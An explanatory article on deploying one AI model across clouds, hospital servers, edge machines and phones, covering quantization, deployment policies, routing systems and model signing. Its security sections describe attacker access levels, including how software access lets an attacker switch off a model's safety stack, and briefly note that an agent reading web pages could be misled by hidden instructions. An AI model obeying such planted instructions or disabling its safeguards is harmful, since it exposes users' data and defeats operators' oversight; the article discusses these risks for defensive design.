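# Deploying one trained AI model across cloud, edge and user devices under policy control

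## What does it mean to run one trained model in the cloud, at the edge and on user devices?

A trained AI model is stored as a set of files. To deploy it, somebody puts those files on a computer with software that can run them, and lets people or other programs send requests. The computer may be a server in the developer's own data centre, a machine belonging to a cloud company or a customer, a unit in a cabinet on a factory floor, or a phone. A *deployment policy* is the set of rules for which versions of the model may run in which of these places, and under what conditions. These choices affect speed and cost. They also affect safety, because a developer can monitor and correct a model on its own servers much more easily than a copy on a user's phone.

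Suppose a developer trains an assistant that answers questions about medicines and offers it in three places. The website sends each question to a data centre, which returns the answer. A hospital that wants patient records to stay in the building runs the assistant on its own server. Nurses on home visits often have no signal, so they use a phone app that runs a copy on the phone itself. The developer will market all three as one assistant, but whether they are one model depends on exactly what the developer sent to each place.

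### Weights, builds and quantization

Most of what the developer sends is *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, of which a large model has billions. *Inference* means running the trained model on an input to get an output, and anyone with the weights and suitable software can do it without asking the developer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts the weights, which form a single digital object, with the know-how behind them, which is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads. People can copy a single object, which makes it possible to deploy the model to a hospital but also makes the weights worth trying to steal.

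Memory is the biggest constraint on running useful models locally, according to *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026). Each weight normally takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so 31 billion weights need about 62 GB before overhead. Google lists a requirement of roughly 69.9 GB, including overhead, for the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, its family of *open-weight models* (models whose weights anyone may download). Using 8 bits per weight reduces this to 34.9 GB, and using 4 bits reduces it to 17.5 GB.

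Storing the numbers with fewer bits in this way is *quantization*. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so the software rounds each weight to one of a few levels. A group of weights shares a scale factor that sets the spacing between levels. The simplest method rounds the weights after training. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, so that training can adjust the weights to compensate for the lost information. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports better overall quality from quantization-aware training, though Google is comparing its own releases. For phones, Google cut the parts of the model that generate text to 2 bits and kept the core reasoning layers at higher precision. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, takes 11.4 GB at 16 bits and 1.1 GB in the phone format, or 0.84 GB without its audio and vision parts.

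The hospital and the phone therefore receive different files. A *build* is one runnable version of a model, with particular weights at a particular precision, packaged for particular software and hardware. Google lets users download separate builds of the same Gemma model for server software, laptop programs and phones. According to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who works on such models, phone hardware varies so much that the usual software generates part of the running code on the device itself. Two phones with the same download may therefore run different code. Generating this code can take more than a minute for a large model on Apple's neural processor.

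### How far it is the same model

In the strictest sense, two machines run the same model when they hold identical weights at identical precision. The data centre and the hospital could meet that standard if the hospital bought enough hardware. If it bought less and took the 4-bit build, it would have a copy with rounded numbers, close to the original but not equal to it. (Whether such a copy also behaves as safely is a question for experiment.)

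Even at 4 bits, a 31-billion-weight model needs far more memory than an ordinary phone can spare, so the phone app will almost certainly carry a smaller model, with its own weights, under the same brand. A nurse who has found the website reliable therefore has little evidence that the app is too. Google's model card for Gemma 4 shows how large the difference can be. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the 31-billion-weight model scores 85.2%, and the two phone-sized models score 69.4% and 60.0%. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American school students, the scores are 89.2%, 42.5% and 37.5%.

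Commercial products mix these cases. In June 2026, Apple announced a family of five models, two for its devices and three for servers. All five started from a common foundation in training, so shared ancestry is a fair description of them. Apple then specialised each model and compressed it for its hardware. One device model has 3 billion weights. The other has 20 billion, too many for any iPhone to hold in working memory, so the phone keeps them in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. A year earlier, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) described a device model of about 3 billion weights, trained for 2-bit storage, and a server model with a different architecture.

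The model on a phone is sometimes only loosely derived from the original. Separate Concerns reports that mobile engineers routinely remove parts of a model or shrink its layers, and at times write a new phone-friendly model from scratch and train it to imitate the original, a method known as distillation. A model made this way has little in common with the original beyond the behaviour it learned to imitate.

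### Five environments

An *environment* is the place where a build runs, including its hardware, network connection, operator and likely attackers. Every environment has the same four roles. The *developer* trains the model. The *distributor*, which may be an organisation or a piece of software, delivers a build from the developer to the machines that run it. The *operator* runs those machines, and the *user* sends the requests. (The law defines these roles differently, and EU law gives "distributor" a narrower meaning.) One party often fills several roles. A developer that runs the model on its own website is also the distributor and operator. In the hospital, the IT department is the operator and the nurses are users, while the patients, whose records the model reads, have none of these roles. A phone's owner is both user and operator, within limits that the phone's maker sets.

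The table below compares five environments. "Edge" means computers on or near the site where data is produced, such as factory gateways, vehicles and base stations. "Traffic" means the requests and the answers. The memory figures in the first four rows are manufacturer's specifications, so they show what a buyer can get, not what a typical site has. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory for each graphics processor (GPU) in its current data-centre rack, which holds 72 GPUs. For companies that want a machine on their own premises, NVIDIA sells an eight-GPU server that draws about 14 kilowatts. At the edge, its Jetson boards for robots and similar machines run on 7 to 130 watts. According to Separate Concerns, the source of the phone figure, the operating system may kill an app that uses more memory than that.

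| Environment | Memory for the model | Connection | Who operates the machine | Who can touch the hardware | Who can see the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud | 288 GB per GPU, 20.7 TB per rack | Fast and permanent | Developer | Developer's data-centre staff | Developer |
| Another company's cloud | As above | Fast and permanent | Cloud company, with the developer or a customer running the software | Cloud company's staff | Whoever runs the software; the cloud company too, unless technical measures shut it out |
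| Customer's data centre | Up to 2.1 TB in one server, often far less | Local network; internet link optional | Customer's IT staff | Customer's staff and contractors | Customer; the developer only if the customer sends logs |
| Edge machine | 8 to 128 GB | Often narrow or intermittent | Site owner, or a firm that manages many such machines | Site staff, visitors, sometimes passers-by | Site owner or managing firm, and any cloud service the machine reports to |
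| User device | About 2 GB on a phone with 8 GB; more on a laptop | Wi-Fi or mobile, sometimes none | User, within the maker's limits | User, and anyone who borrows or steals the device | User, the app and the operating system; outsiders if the app sends data on |

One data-centre rack has about ten thousand times the memory that a model can count on in a phone. Phones will not close this gap soon, because memory has become expensive. The Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro, and *Big downgrade* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a leak that several Android makers plan budget phones with only 4 GB for 2027. The leak is unconfirmed, but it is consistent with rising memory prices.

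Phones also differ in which models they can run. Google's built-in phone model, Gemini Nano, had reached over 140 million devices by April, according to McCullough's *Gemma 4* (2026). Its successor, Gemini Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4 and needs newer hardware. In late August, Keverenge's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) listed only seven phone models that supported it. A rule that allows a model "on phones" therefore leaves open which phones can run it.

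A server in the hospital's basement belongs in the third row and a diagnostic device at the bedside in the fourth, but many machines fall between the rows. Who owns the building also doesn't always determine who can see the traffic. The most capable of Apple's three server models runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's cloud, and Apple states that nobody, including Apple, can store or share the user data there. How far hardware can guarantee this is a separate technical question.

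A 2024 RAND report on protecting weights also named five environments, but divided them differently. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists them as training, research, internal deployment, public access over an interface, and deployment on a customer's premises. Three of these are internal to the developer, and phones are not on the list. That makes sense for the strongest models, which are too big for a phone, but it leaves out most of the machines that run smaller models.

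### Why move a model outward

Data centres offer a lot of memory, so there needs to be a reason to run a model elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, lists the usual reasons: low latency (a short wait for the answer), lower bandwidth use, stronger data residency, possibly lower cost, and the ability to keep working when the connection drops.

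The simplest reason to run a model on a device or at the edge is to save bandwidth. A camera that recognises a fault itself can send one line of text instead of a day of video. Latency is the deciding reason for a vehicle or an industrial controller, which cannot wait on a network that might stall. It is a weaker reason for a chat assistant, because a phone's chip is slow to compute a long answer. Avoiding the round trip to a data centre helps only if the model is small enough to run quickly on the phone.

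The hospital runs the model locally for data residency, meaning that data stays in a particular building or country. That is a good reason, but local inference does not guarantee residency, because the software around the model can still send data to a vendor abroad. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that many devices arrive with cloud services switched on by default, and advises organisations to look for hidden transfers.

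Cost is the most contested reason for running a model locally. Somebody who asks a chatbot three questions a day costs its provider little. An agent, meaning a model that carries out many steps by itself, may read documents and run searches all day, and every step in the cloud adds to the bill. Mitchell accepts this but notes that local inference moves the cost into hardware, energy and management rather than removing it, and that firms such as Intel, which make the cost argument loudly, sell the hardware. Local inference is also less efficient, because a data centre can process many people's requests in one batch using a single copy of the weights, while a phone serves one person and rarely batches requests. The developer therefore saves money, but the total cost may well rise, and the user's battery drains faster.

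A model in the cloud can't be used without a network connection. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* advertises its two small models as able to run completely offline on phones and hobbyist boards. For a nurse visiting a house without signal, a weaker assistant that works offline is more useful than no assistant.

Few of these systems stay offline for good, however. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, edge AI is often hybrid. The device runs inference and relies on the cloud for new versions of the model, for coordination and monitoring, or as a fallback when the local model can't handle a task. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also treats hybrid deployment as a standard form, beside cloud and edge. One product can therefore occupy several rows of the table at once, and a lost connection creates a safety problem as well as a practical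 one. The nurse's phone keeps answering, but until it reconnects, it receives no corrections and nobody sees its answers.

### Three levels of attacker access

What an attacker can do to a model depends on how close the attacker can get, and three levels are enough for most purposes.

An attacker with *questions only* sends inputs and reads answers, as any user can. The operator can place a *safety stack* between the attacker and the model, with protections such as input and output classifiers, usage limits, logging and account controls. *Software access* means running code on the machine, through malware, a stolen password or a job in the IT department. With enough privileges, the attacker also gains *white-box access*, the ability to read the weights and the model's internal values, and can then switch off any part of the safety stack that runs on that machine. *Physical possession* means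 having the machine long enough to copy its storage, start it with other software or open the case.

RAND's 2024 report also treats "nontrivial access to data or networks" and unauthorised physical access to systems as separate categories of weight theft, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The full list has 38 distinct routes of attack, and the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

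Having one level of access doesn't always mean having the levels below it. A thief with a locked and encrypted phone has possession but, for the moment, no software access. Somebody who spreads malware to a million phones can have software access to all of them without ever touching one.

The environments differ most in the level of access people have by default. Members of the public can only send questions to a model in the developer's cloud, and would have to commit a crime to get further access. The hospital's administrators have software access and possession because their job requires it, so the developer must trust them or find a technical substitute for trust. On a phone, every customer has possession from the day of purchase. The security study *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) indicates how much possession can expose, cataloguing 1,137 model files from Apple devices and firmware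 images, including 463 from a single test iPhone.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Gemma, so keeping them secret is not a concern. The levels still matter because they determine who can alter a copy that someone else relies on. A stranger with software access to the hospital's server can change what the nurses read, which they could not do by editing their own copy of Gemma.

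## How does a deployment policy choose where a model runs?

The hospital could run the medicines assistant on the server in the basement, a spare computer on the ward, the nurses' phones, or the developer's cloud if it is willing to send questions there. To choose among them, a policy has to compare factors that have no common unit, such as half a second of delay and the chance that somebody copies patient records. Policies usually solve this by leaving some of these factors out of the comparison.

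### Hard rules before scores

Write *b* for a build and *e* for an environment. The policy has hard rules *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, and each rule either passes or fails the pair (*b*, *e*). One rule might check that the licence allows the use, another that the build fits in the machine's memory. Only pairs that pass all *k* rules stay in the running. The policy then gives each of those pairs a score,

*S*(*b*, *e*) = *a*₁ × quality + *a*₂ × speed + *a*₃ × cheapness + *a*₄ × protection,

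and picks the pair with the highest. Speed is a mark for low delay, cheapness for low cost, and protection for low exposure, where exposure means how easily the wrong people can get at the data or the weights. The multipliers *a*₁ to *a*₄ add up to one and express how much the organisation cares about each item. If no pair passes the rules, the policy places the model nowhere.

An invented example shows why the rules come first. Suppose the hospital drops the rules and treats protection as just another item in the score. Each place gets a mark from 0 to 10 for each item, and the column headings give the multiplier for each mark.

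| Place (all numbers invented) | Quality × 0.3 | Speed × 0.4 | Cheapness × 0.1 | Protection × 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement server | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Developer's cloud | 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Ward computer with unidentified software | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6.6 |

The ward computer scores highest, even though it gets zero for protection because nobody knows what is running on it. It scores 1.8 points lower than the basement server on protection but 2.0 points higher on speed. A hard rule that machines may run only approved software would exclude the ward computer before scoring, however fast it was, and the policy would choose the basement server.

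The hospital could raise the multiplier for protection instead. But to guarantee that a machine with no protection never beats one with a protection mark of 8, whatever their other marks, the multiplier would have to be about 0.56, more than all the others together. Even between two acceptable machines, one extra mark for protection would then outweigh one extra mark on everything else combined. A weighted sum cannot express the view that privacy violations are "unacceptable at any cost", a weakness Malepati (2025) concedes in the score used by *IslandRun*, a theoretical design for sharing requests among personal devices, private servers and public clouds.

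A hard rule rejects a build that is one megabyte over a memory limit just as it rejects one that is ten gigabytes over, and every added rule makes it more likely that nothing passes. If the rules leave the hospital with no assistant, its nurses may paste questions into a public chatbot, which could be worse than some of the places the rules excluded. It therefore makes sense to reserve hard rules for conditions the organisation would never trade away, and to leave everything else to the score.

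### Admission and routing

A deployment policy controls where a model runs at two points. The first is *admission*, which determines whether a build may be installed on a machine. The second is *routing*, which determines which of the machines that have admitted a build will handle a particular request. A routing rule therefore depends on the request as well as the build and the environment.

Admission is usually the slower decision, because moving several gigabytes of weights takes far longer than redirecting a request. *Online Learning for Multi-Layer Hierarchical Inference under Partial and Policy-Dependent Feedback* (2026) accounts for this by having each machine choose which models to hold only once every *D* time slots. The machine chooses a set that fits in its memory, weighing how well the set would answer the expected requests against a penalty, proportional to size, for each model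 it does not already hold.

Both decisions use much the same facts to answer different questions. In the table below, *attestation* means signed evidence from hardware about which software a machine is running.

| Input | Question at admission | Question at routing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Does it allow this organisation to run the build here? | Does it cover this user and purpose? |
| Model risk | Is the model safe enough to leave the developer's servers? | May this user reach this model? |
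| Data sensitivity | What is the most sensitive data this machine may handle? | What does this request contain? |
| Jurisdiction | May the weights go to this country? | May this person's data go there? |
| Hardware | Does the machine have the memory, storage and software? | How much is free at the moment? |
| Attestation | Is the machine running approved software? | Is the evidence still recent? |
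| Connection | Can the machine receive updates and send logs? | Is there a connection now? |

A bad routing decision exposes one request, whereas admitting the wrong machine gives the weights to someone who should not have them and exposes every request that machine later receives.

Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps* gives app developers four routing modes, which illustrate the difference between a preference and a rule. In "prefer on device" mode, the app tries the phone's model first. If that model is missing or cannot handle the type of request, the software logs an error on the phone and sends the request to the cloud. In "only on device" mode, the same failure produces an error message and the request is not sent. The two cloud modes work similarly, except that "prefer in cloud" falls back to the phone only when the phone is offline. If a nurse has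 typed in a patient's name, "prefer on device" is the wrong setting, because it sends the name to the cloud whenever the phone's model cannot answer. The app can check which model answered only afterwards, when it is too late to keep the name on the phone.

IslandRun gives each request a sensitivity between 0 and 1 and each place it could run a privacy level on the same scale. A place is eligible only if its privacy level is at least as high as the request's sensitivity and it has enough free capacity. In Malepati's example, a doctor asks about treating a particular diabetic patient, a request with a sensitivity of 0.9. The doctor's laptop is too busy, a private server's privacy level of 0.8 is too low, and the public cloud is not allowed, so the request goes to a home storage server with a level of 1.0. When the doctor then asks about common complications of diabetes, with a sensitivity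 of 0.3, the cloud is allowed.

Malepati's design has not been tested in experiments, and its description and algorithm differ on what happens when no location is eligible. In the description, the system returns an error, but in the algorithm, it sends the request to the local device. This keeps the data private, which is the more important concern, but the device may have just failed the capacity rule. The user would then get a very slow answer or a crash instead of a clear refusal.

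### Nexus

The most complete recent example of rules before scores on user devices is Nexus, a system from the Indian company QpiAI that chooses, delivers and tests models for phones, laptops and desktops. Its makers, Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, start with an app that reports the device's memory, storage and software to a server. The server lists candidates, each of them one model at one precision, and puts them through four gates in order:

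1. *Trust and licence*: does the model come from an acceptable source, and do its terms allow the use?
2. *Runtime support*: can the device's software run this kind of file?
3. *Memory fit*: does the build fit in memory with a margin to spare?
4. *Free storage*: is there room to keep the file?

A candidate that fails at any gate is out. The gates are ordinary code, so the same facts always produce the same result.

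Language models are used only after that. One agent searches the web for current test results, another proposes a choice from the surviving candidates, a third checks the proposal against the scores and the device's memory budget, and a fourth makes the decision. Ordinary code then matches the decision to an entry on the approved list, so the agents cannot introduce a build that the gates rejected. This precaution is sensible because one agent reads web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions. Shekar and colleagues have not yet tested their agents against such attacks, but a misled agent could at most pick a poor candidate from the approved list.

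The user receives three recommendations and a list of models that the device should not run, and can ask for a different choice. The server then quantizes and packages the chosen model. Before loading it, the app on the device also checks whether enough memory is free for the model at that moment. The server cannot do this in advance, because free memory depends on which other apps are open.

"Safe" here means safe for the device. The gates don't test whether the model gives dangerous answers. The design grew out of an early experiment in which Shekar and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, on a Samsung phone with 8 GB of memory. They report that the phone never recovered and had damage to its processor and motherboard. They observed this once and have not reproduced it. It would be unusual, because a phone's operating system normally closes an app that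 takes too much memory. Even if the model did not cause the damage, the gates are worth having to guard against crashes and lost data.

A test of the gates paired five builds of the Qwen3 model with eight emulated devices, giving 40 pairs. All 17 pairs Nexus labelled "recommended" or "fits" loaded. Of the 8 it labelled "tight", meaning the user should close other apps first, 3 loaded and 5 failed. Of the 15 it labelled "won't fit", 14 failed and 1 loaded, so the gates were slightly too strict there. In a separate test of the second check, the desktop app decided correctly in all 15 cases, running 9 models and refusing 6.

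These results are encouraging but the samples are small. If the 17 pairs were a random sample, a true failure rate of 16% would still produce 17 successes about one time in twenty. The emulated devices were also just server processes with limited memory and processor cores, so they had no battery, no heat and no phone operating system competing for memory. Only one real phone took part, a POCO F6 with 8 GB. (On test questions, its answers nearly always matched those of a server running the same file.)

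That phone does supply a clear example of the second check at work. The team tried to load LFM2.5, a model with 2.6 billion weights, at 4 bits. The app estimated that it needed about 2.5 GB in total, including the *cache*, the working memory that grows as a conversation gets longer. The app also keeps 450 MB free for the operating system, so it was looking for

2.5 GB + 0.45 GB = 2.95 GB.

With other apps open, the phone had 2.7 to 2.9 GB free, so the app did not load the model. Without the reserve, the app would have loaded it and left the operating system as little as 0.2 GB. A smaller model from the same family, with 1.2 billion weights in a 661 MB file, loaded and ran at about 21 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second.

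So a phone sold with 8 GB could not safely give 2.5 GB to a model in daily use, which is consistent with the working limit of about 2 GB in the previous section's table. A policy therefore should not approve builds based on a phone's advertised memory. The reserve must also cover errors in the memory estimate. In tests on a server, Nexus's scorer underestimated the memory needs of 4-bit files by 10 to 18%. For a model of this size, the error would be roughly 0.25 to 0.55 GB, about as much as the whole reserve.

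### More weights or more bits

Once the gates have fixed how much memory is available, the policy can use it for more weights at low precision or fewer weights at high precision. Nexus's first scorer always took the highest precision that would fit. In all 64 test scenarios, it chose a model with under a billion weights, even on devices with room for a much better one.

Shekar and colleagues therefore compared real files from one model family, SmolLM2, at different sizes and precisions. They measured *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. The model with 1.7 billion weights at 3 bits took up 860 MB and had a perplexity of 12.9, while the model with 360 million weights at 16 bits took up 724 MB and had a perplexity of 16.9. This comparison slightly favours the larger model, which needed about a fifth more memory. But the larger model at lower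 precision also did better when both files were around 270 MB, where the model with 360 million weights at 4 bits had a perplexity of 17.3 and the one with 135 million at 16 bits had a perplexity of 23.0.

The larger model loses its advantage below about 3 bits. At 2 bits, the 1.7-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 17.0, no better than the much smaller model at full precision. Shekar and colleagues cite an earlier study of models on ordinary hardware that put the threshold at about 3.5 bits. These models were all quantized after training. Google's phone builds of Gemma 4 and Apple's 2025 device model use as few as 2 bits, but their developers trained them for that precision, so the threshold does not necessarily apply to them.

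How the software rounds the weights also matters. A few passages of ordinary text are enough to estimate which weights matter most, and the quantizer can then round those more carefully. For the 1.7-billion-weight model at 4 bits, this cut the gap between its predictions and the original's by about 70% without enlarging the file. Nexus now gives priority to the largest model that fits at 3 to 4 bits, and goes below 4 bits only when no larger option fits. With this rule it picked a model under a billion weights in 24 of the 64 scenarios, though its catalogue had also grown by then.

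For the nurse's phone, this favors a heavily compressed larger model over a small one at full precision. But compression still lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions, where the 1.7-billion-weight model scored 71.0% at 16 bits and 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points less in three common 4-bit formats. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a policy that ranks builds by perplexity doesn't test whether they still refuse dangerous requests.

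### What other systems enforce

Filtering first and scoring afterwards predates language models. Kubernetes, the open-source software that many organisations use to spread programs of every kind over a group of machines, works this way. Its scheduler removes the machines that cannot meet a program's requirements, for instance because they lack memory, and ranks the rest. Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework* describes the ranking as a weighted sum of scores. If no machine passes the filters, the program waits. llm-d's *Inference Scheduler* uses filters and scorers to route individual requests within such a group of machines.

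A policy can also rank options without adding up unlike things. NVIDIA's NIM software, which packages language models for data centres, ranks builds first by whether they were made for the exact GPU, then by software engine, then by precision, using each criterion only to break ties on the one before. The method is predictable, but a customer may not notice some effects of the order. NIM ranks some 8-bit formats above 16-bit ones, so a hospital that leaves the choice to the software may get a quantized build. If the machine already holds a fine-tuned version (one trained further for a special purpose), NIM picks that before anything else. NVIDIA tests its quantized builds for accuracy, but the selection criteria include no safety check on the fine-tuned version. According to NVIDIA's *Model Profiles and Selection*, a newer version of the software marks builds that are short of memory and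 suggests a shorter maximum conversation length that would make them fit.

*Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) combines the two methods. Its selector first excludes models whose predicted cost or delay exceeds a hard limit. It then ranks the rest by predicted quality, using cost and delay only to choose among models with nearly equal predicted quality. When no model qualifies, it reports which limit prevented a selection, which is more helpful to an operator than a refusal without a reason.

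When a website first asks for Chrome's built-in model, Gemini Nano, on an ordinary computer, the browser decides whether the computer can run it. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) lists the requirements: at least 22 GB of free storage, an unmetered internet connection, and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with four processor cores. (Ubergizmo (2026) gives the storage requirement as 20 GB, for a model of about 4 GB.) According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser also runs a short graphics test to choose between a larger and a smaller version, and deletes the model if free storage later falls too low. Almost all of these rules concern the computer's capacity. An employer can switch the model off, but none of the listed requirements concerns whether malware already controls the computer.

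Rules about privacy and location need more preparation because machines do not come with reliable information about which country they are in or who can see their data. In *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum*, Su and colleagues (2026) label each machine in a Kubernetes test system with its location, provider and security level. Their workload is a hospital's, with separate programs for appointments, patient records and vital signs. The system considers speed or load only among placements that satisfy the privacy rules. They also control the network path, because a record sent between two machines in Europe could still pass through a switch elsewhere.

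PayPal's system for routing requests from employees and applications is the only one here with evidence from large-scale use. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day for more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. It chooses among more than 100 models. Open-weight models run inside PayPal's private network, and the others run at outside providers. Open Policy Agent, a widely used rule engine, checks who may use which model and how much they may spend. Access rules come in layers, and each layer can only narrow what the layers above it allow, apart from certain pilot programmes. A department's administrator can switch off a model but cannot enable one the company has blocked. The gateway applies these rules before it obtains the provider's key, which callers never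 hold, so they cannot simply bypass the check.

For sensitive uses, the gateway also inspects the text before it leaves the company. It can block the request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and then restore the originals in the answer. If the inspection cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request. It also rejects requests when the access rules are unavailable, but keeps working if only the monitoring fails. When an update to the rules fails, it keeps using the last good version. This avoids an outage, but a model PayPal has just banned could stay available for a while. The core checks add little delay, with a median of 4 milliseconds in a benchmark.

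PayPal's setup is weaker on control over location. Where it can, PayPal reaches models such as Claude and Gemini through a global Google service, which helps reliability by avoiding dependence on a single region. A hospital with a data residency rule would instead need to restrict processing to permitted regions.

Some routing research leaves security out of the decision. *Efficient Routing of Inference Requests across LLM Instances in Cloud-Edge Computing* (2025) searches for the best trade-offs among answer quality, cost and response time, but none of these criteria would penalize a fast server in a country where policy prohibits sending the data. *PRISM* (2025) does consider privacy. The device estimates how sensitive the names and other details in a request are, and a "soft" gate then sends the request to the cloud, keeps it on the device, or divides the work. This allows finer distinctions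 than a fixed threshold, but whether a patient's record stays on the device then depends on a statistical estimate.

The table compares the systems that set hard rules in some form. "Admission" includes the choice of a build for a machine.

| System | Decision | Hard rules | How it ranks the rest | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus (Shekar and colleagues) | Admission | Source, licence, software, memory, storage | Language-model agents | No recommendation; the app refuses to load |
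| Chrome (Google) | Admission | Operating system, storage, processor, connection | Graphics speed | No download |
| Kubernetes | Admission | Resources and operator's labels | Weighted score | Program waits |
| NIM (NVIDIA) | Admission | Hardware compatibility | Ordered list | Generic build, if one fits |
| Su and colleagues | Admission and network path | Location, provider, security level | Speed and load | System reports a failure |
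| PayPal's gateway (Sasidharan and colleagues) | Routing | User's access, budget, sensitive content | Preset priorities | Request refused |
| Android apps (Google) | Routing | Device or cloud, in the "only" modes | App's stated preference | Error |
| IslandRun (Malepati) | Routing | Privacy level, free capacity | Weighted score | Error in the text, local device in the algorithm |

Capacity rules are the most common, probably because they are easy to check and a model that is too big crashes immediately. By contrast, a model running on a compromised machine appears to work normally. No system in the table covers all seven inputs from the earlier list.

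### Bad inputs to good rules

Even a strictly enforced hard rule can give the wrong answer if the facts it uses are wrong. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on accurate labels. If an administrator labels a machine in New York as European, it will pass every European residency rule. The obvious remedy is to take labels from attestation, or at least to stop ordinary programs and users from editing them.

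Someone also has to turn the organisation's requirements into rules. Su and colleagues tested language models from 2024 on this task, using 90 instructions in plain English. The best, GPT-4o, produced a correct and working configuration for 95.6% of them. In one typical error, a model told to keep health data in the EU wrote a rule requiring the label "eu_region", which no machine had. A checking program caught this by comparing the rule with the real labels. Other mistakes were more dangerous, because a network rule that named no specific traffic was valid but did nothing. The program caught those too, by looking at what the system did after the change. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a human can just as easily write a rule that does nothing, so the check is worth keeping.

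Trust scores can give a false sense of precision. Malepati lets the owner of each machine declare its trust level, and combines separate marks for the type of machine, its security certificate and its country. Malepati defines the combined score as the lowest of the three marks in one passage and as their product in another. A private server with marks of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 would score 0.8 under the first definition and 0.72 under the second. Malepati suggests that a healthcare provider might require at least 0.8 for patient data, so this server would pass under the first definition but fail under the second.

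Rules about what a request contains depend on software that detects sensitive text, and this software makes mistakes. Sasidharan and colleagues note that whether a date or a number is sensitive depends on the words around it, and they say their inspection reduces exposure but does not guarantee that all sensitive text is caught. A policy can make PayPal's gateway block every request in which it detects a card number, but the gateway will still let through any card number it fails to detect.

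Admission depends on knowing whether the model file is the one that somebody approved. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that checks digital signatures and records of origin, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. Quarantine is useful when evidence is merely missing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that common Kubernetes checkers verify the packaged software named in a deployment request, so weights that the software fetches separately can arrive unchecked. A newer tool verifies model files, but only for programs that carry the right label, so the files are not checked if someone forgets to add it.

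Some questions cannot be reduced to a rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) finds that rule engines are effective for structural checks, such as rejecting a program that asks for excessive permissions, but much less suited to questions that depend on intent and context, such as whether it is safe to delete a directory because a usable backup exists. A hospital faces a similar question when it replaces an old server. Both machines may pass every rule, but somebody still has to ask why the new supplier wants the patient records copied across before the contract is signed.

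## How does a distributor deliver, update and withdraw a model?

Suppose the developer has finished a 4-bit build of the medicines assistant and wants to put it on 10,000 nurses' phones. The build starts in a *registry*, a server that stores approved versions. On its way to a phone, it passes through storage services and networks that the developer does not run, and anyone who controls one of them could swap the file. The distributor therefore needs a way for each phone to check that it received the right file, and a plan in case that file turns out to be faulty.

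### Packaging, hashing and signing

A build contains the model's weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model works with. Changing the configuration files or the tokenizer can change the model's answers, so distributors package all these files together. The CNCF (2025), a foundation that hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, offers ModelPack, a vendor-neutral specification for such packages.

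The distributor then computes a *hash* of each file, a short string that depends on every bit of the file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit string for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the phone computes the same hash as the distributor, it has the same file. But the phone needs to get the correct hash from a source it can trust, because an attacker who can replace the file on a server can usually replace a hash stored next to it.

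A *digital signature* solves this problem. The developer signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one. If the nurses' app already contains the public key, it can check the build regardless of whose server delivered it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) points out that a compromised distributor can't alter a signed model unnoticed if the recipient checks the signature.

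The main open standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's release in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format in June. The signer lists every file in the package with its hash and signs the whole list once. If somebody swaps the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they edit the list too, the signature check fails. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the method works for any model format.

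Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious builds, so the standard also supports certificates that expire soon after signing. NVIDIA has used the standard for all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model behaves well. If the developer trained an assistant that recommends the wrong dose, its signature will still verify. The developer can add signed claims, such as a test score, but the signature proves only who made them. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, notes that encrypting a download protects it only until it arrives, and that signing the model files does not cover the model's answers. A nurse who receives an answer from a server therefore has no proof of which build produced it.

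### Who vouches for a quantized build?

Quantization changes the weights, so the developer's signature on the 16-bit original does not cover a 4-bit build. The Coalition for Secure AI wants whoever makes a derived build to sign it. The new signature is enough when the developer does the quantizing. On public sites, however, someone else usually does it, and their signature proves who made the file but not that they made it faithfully from the original.

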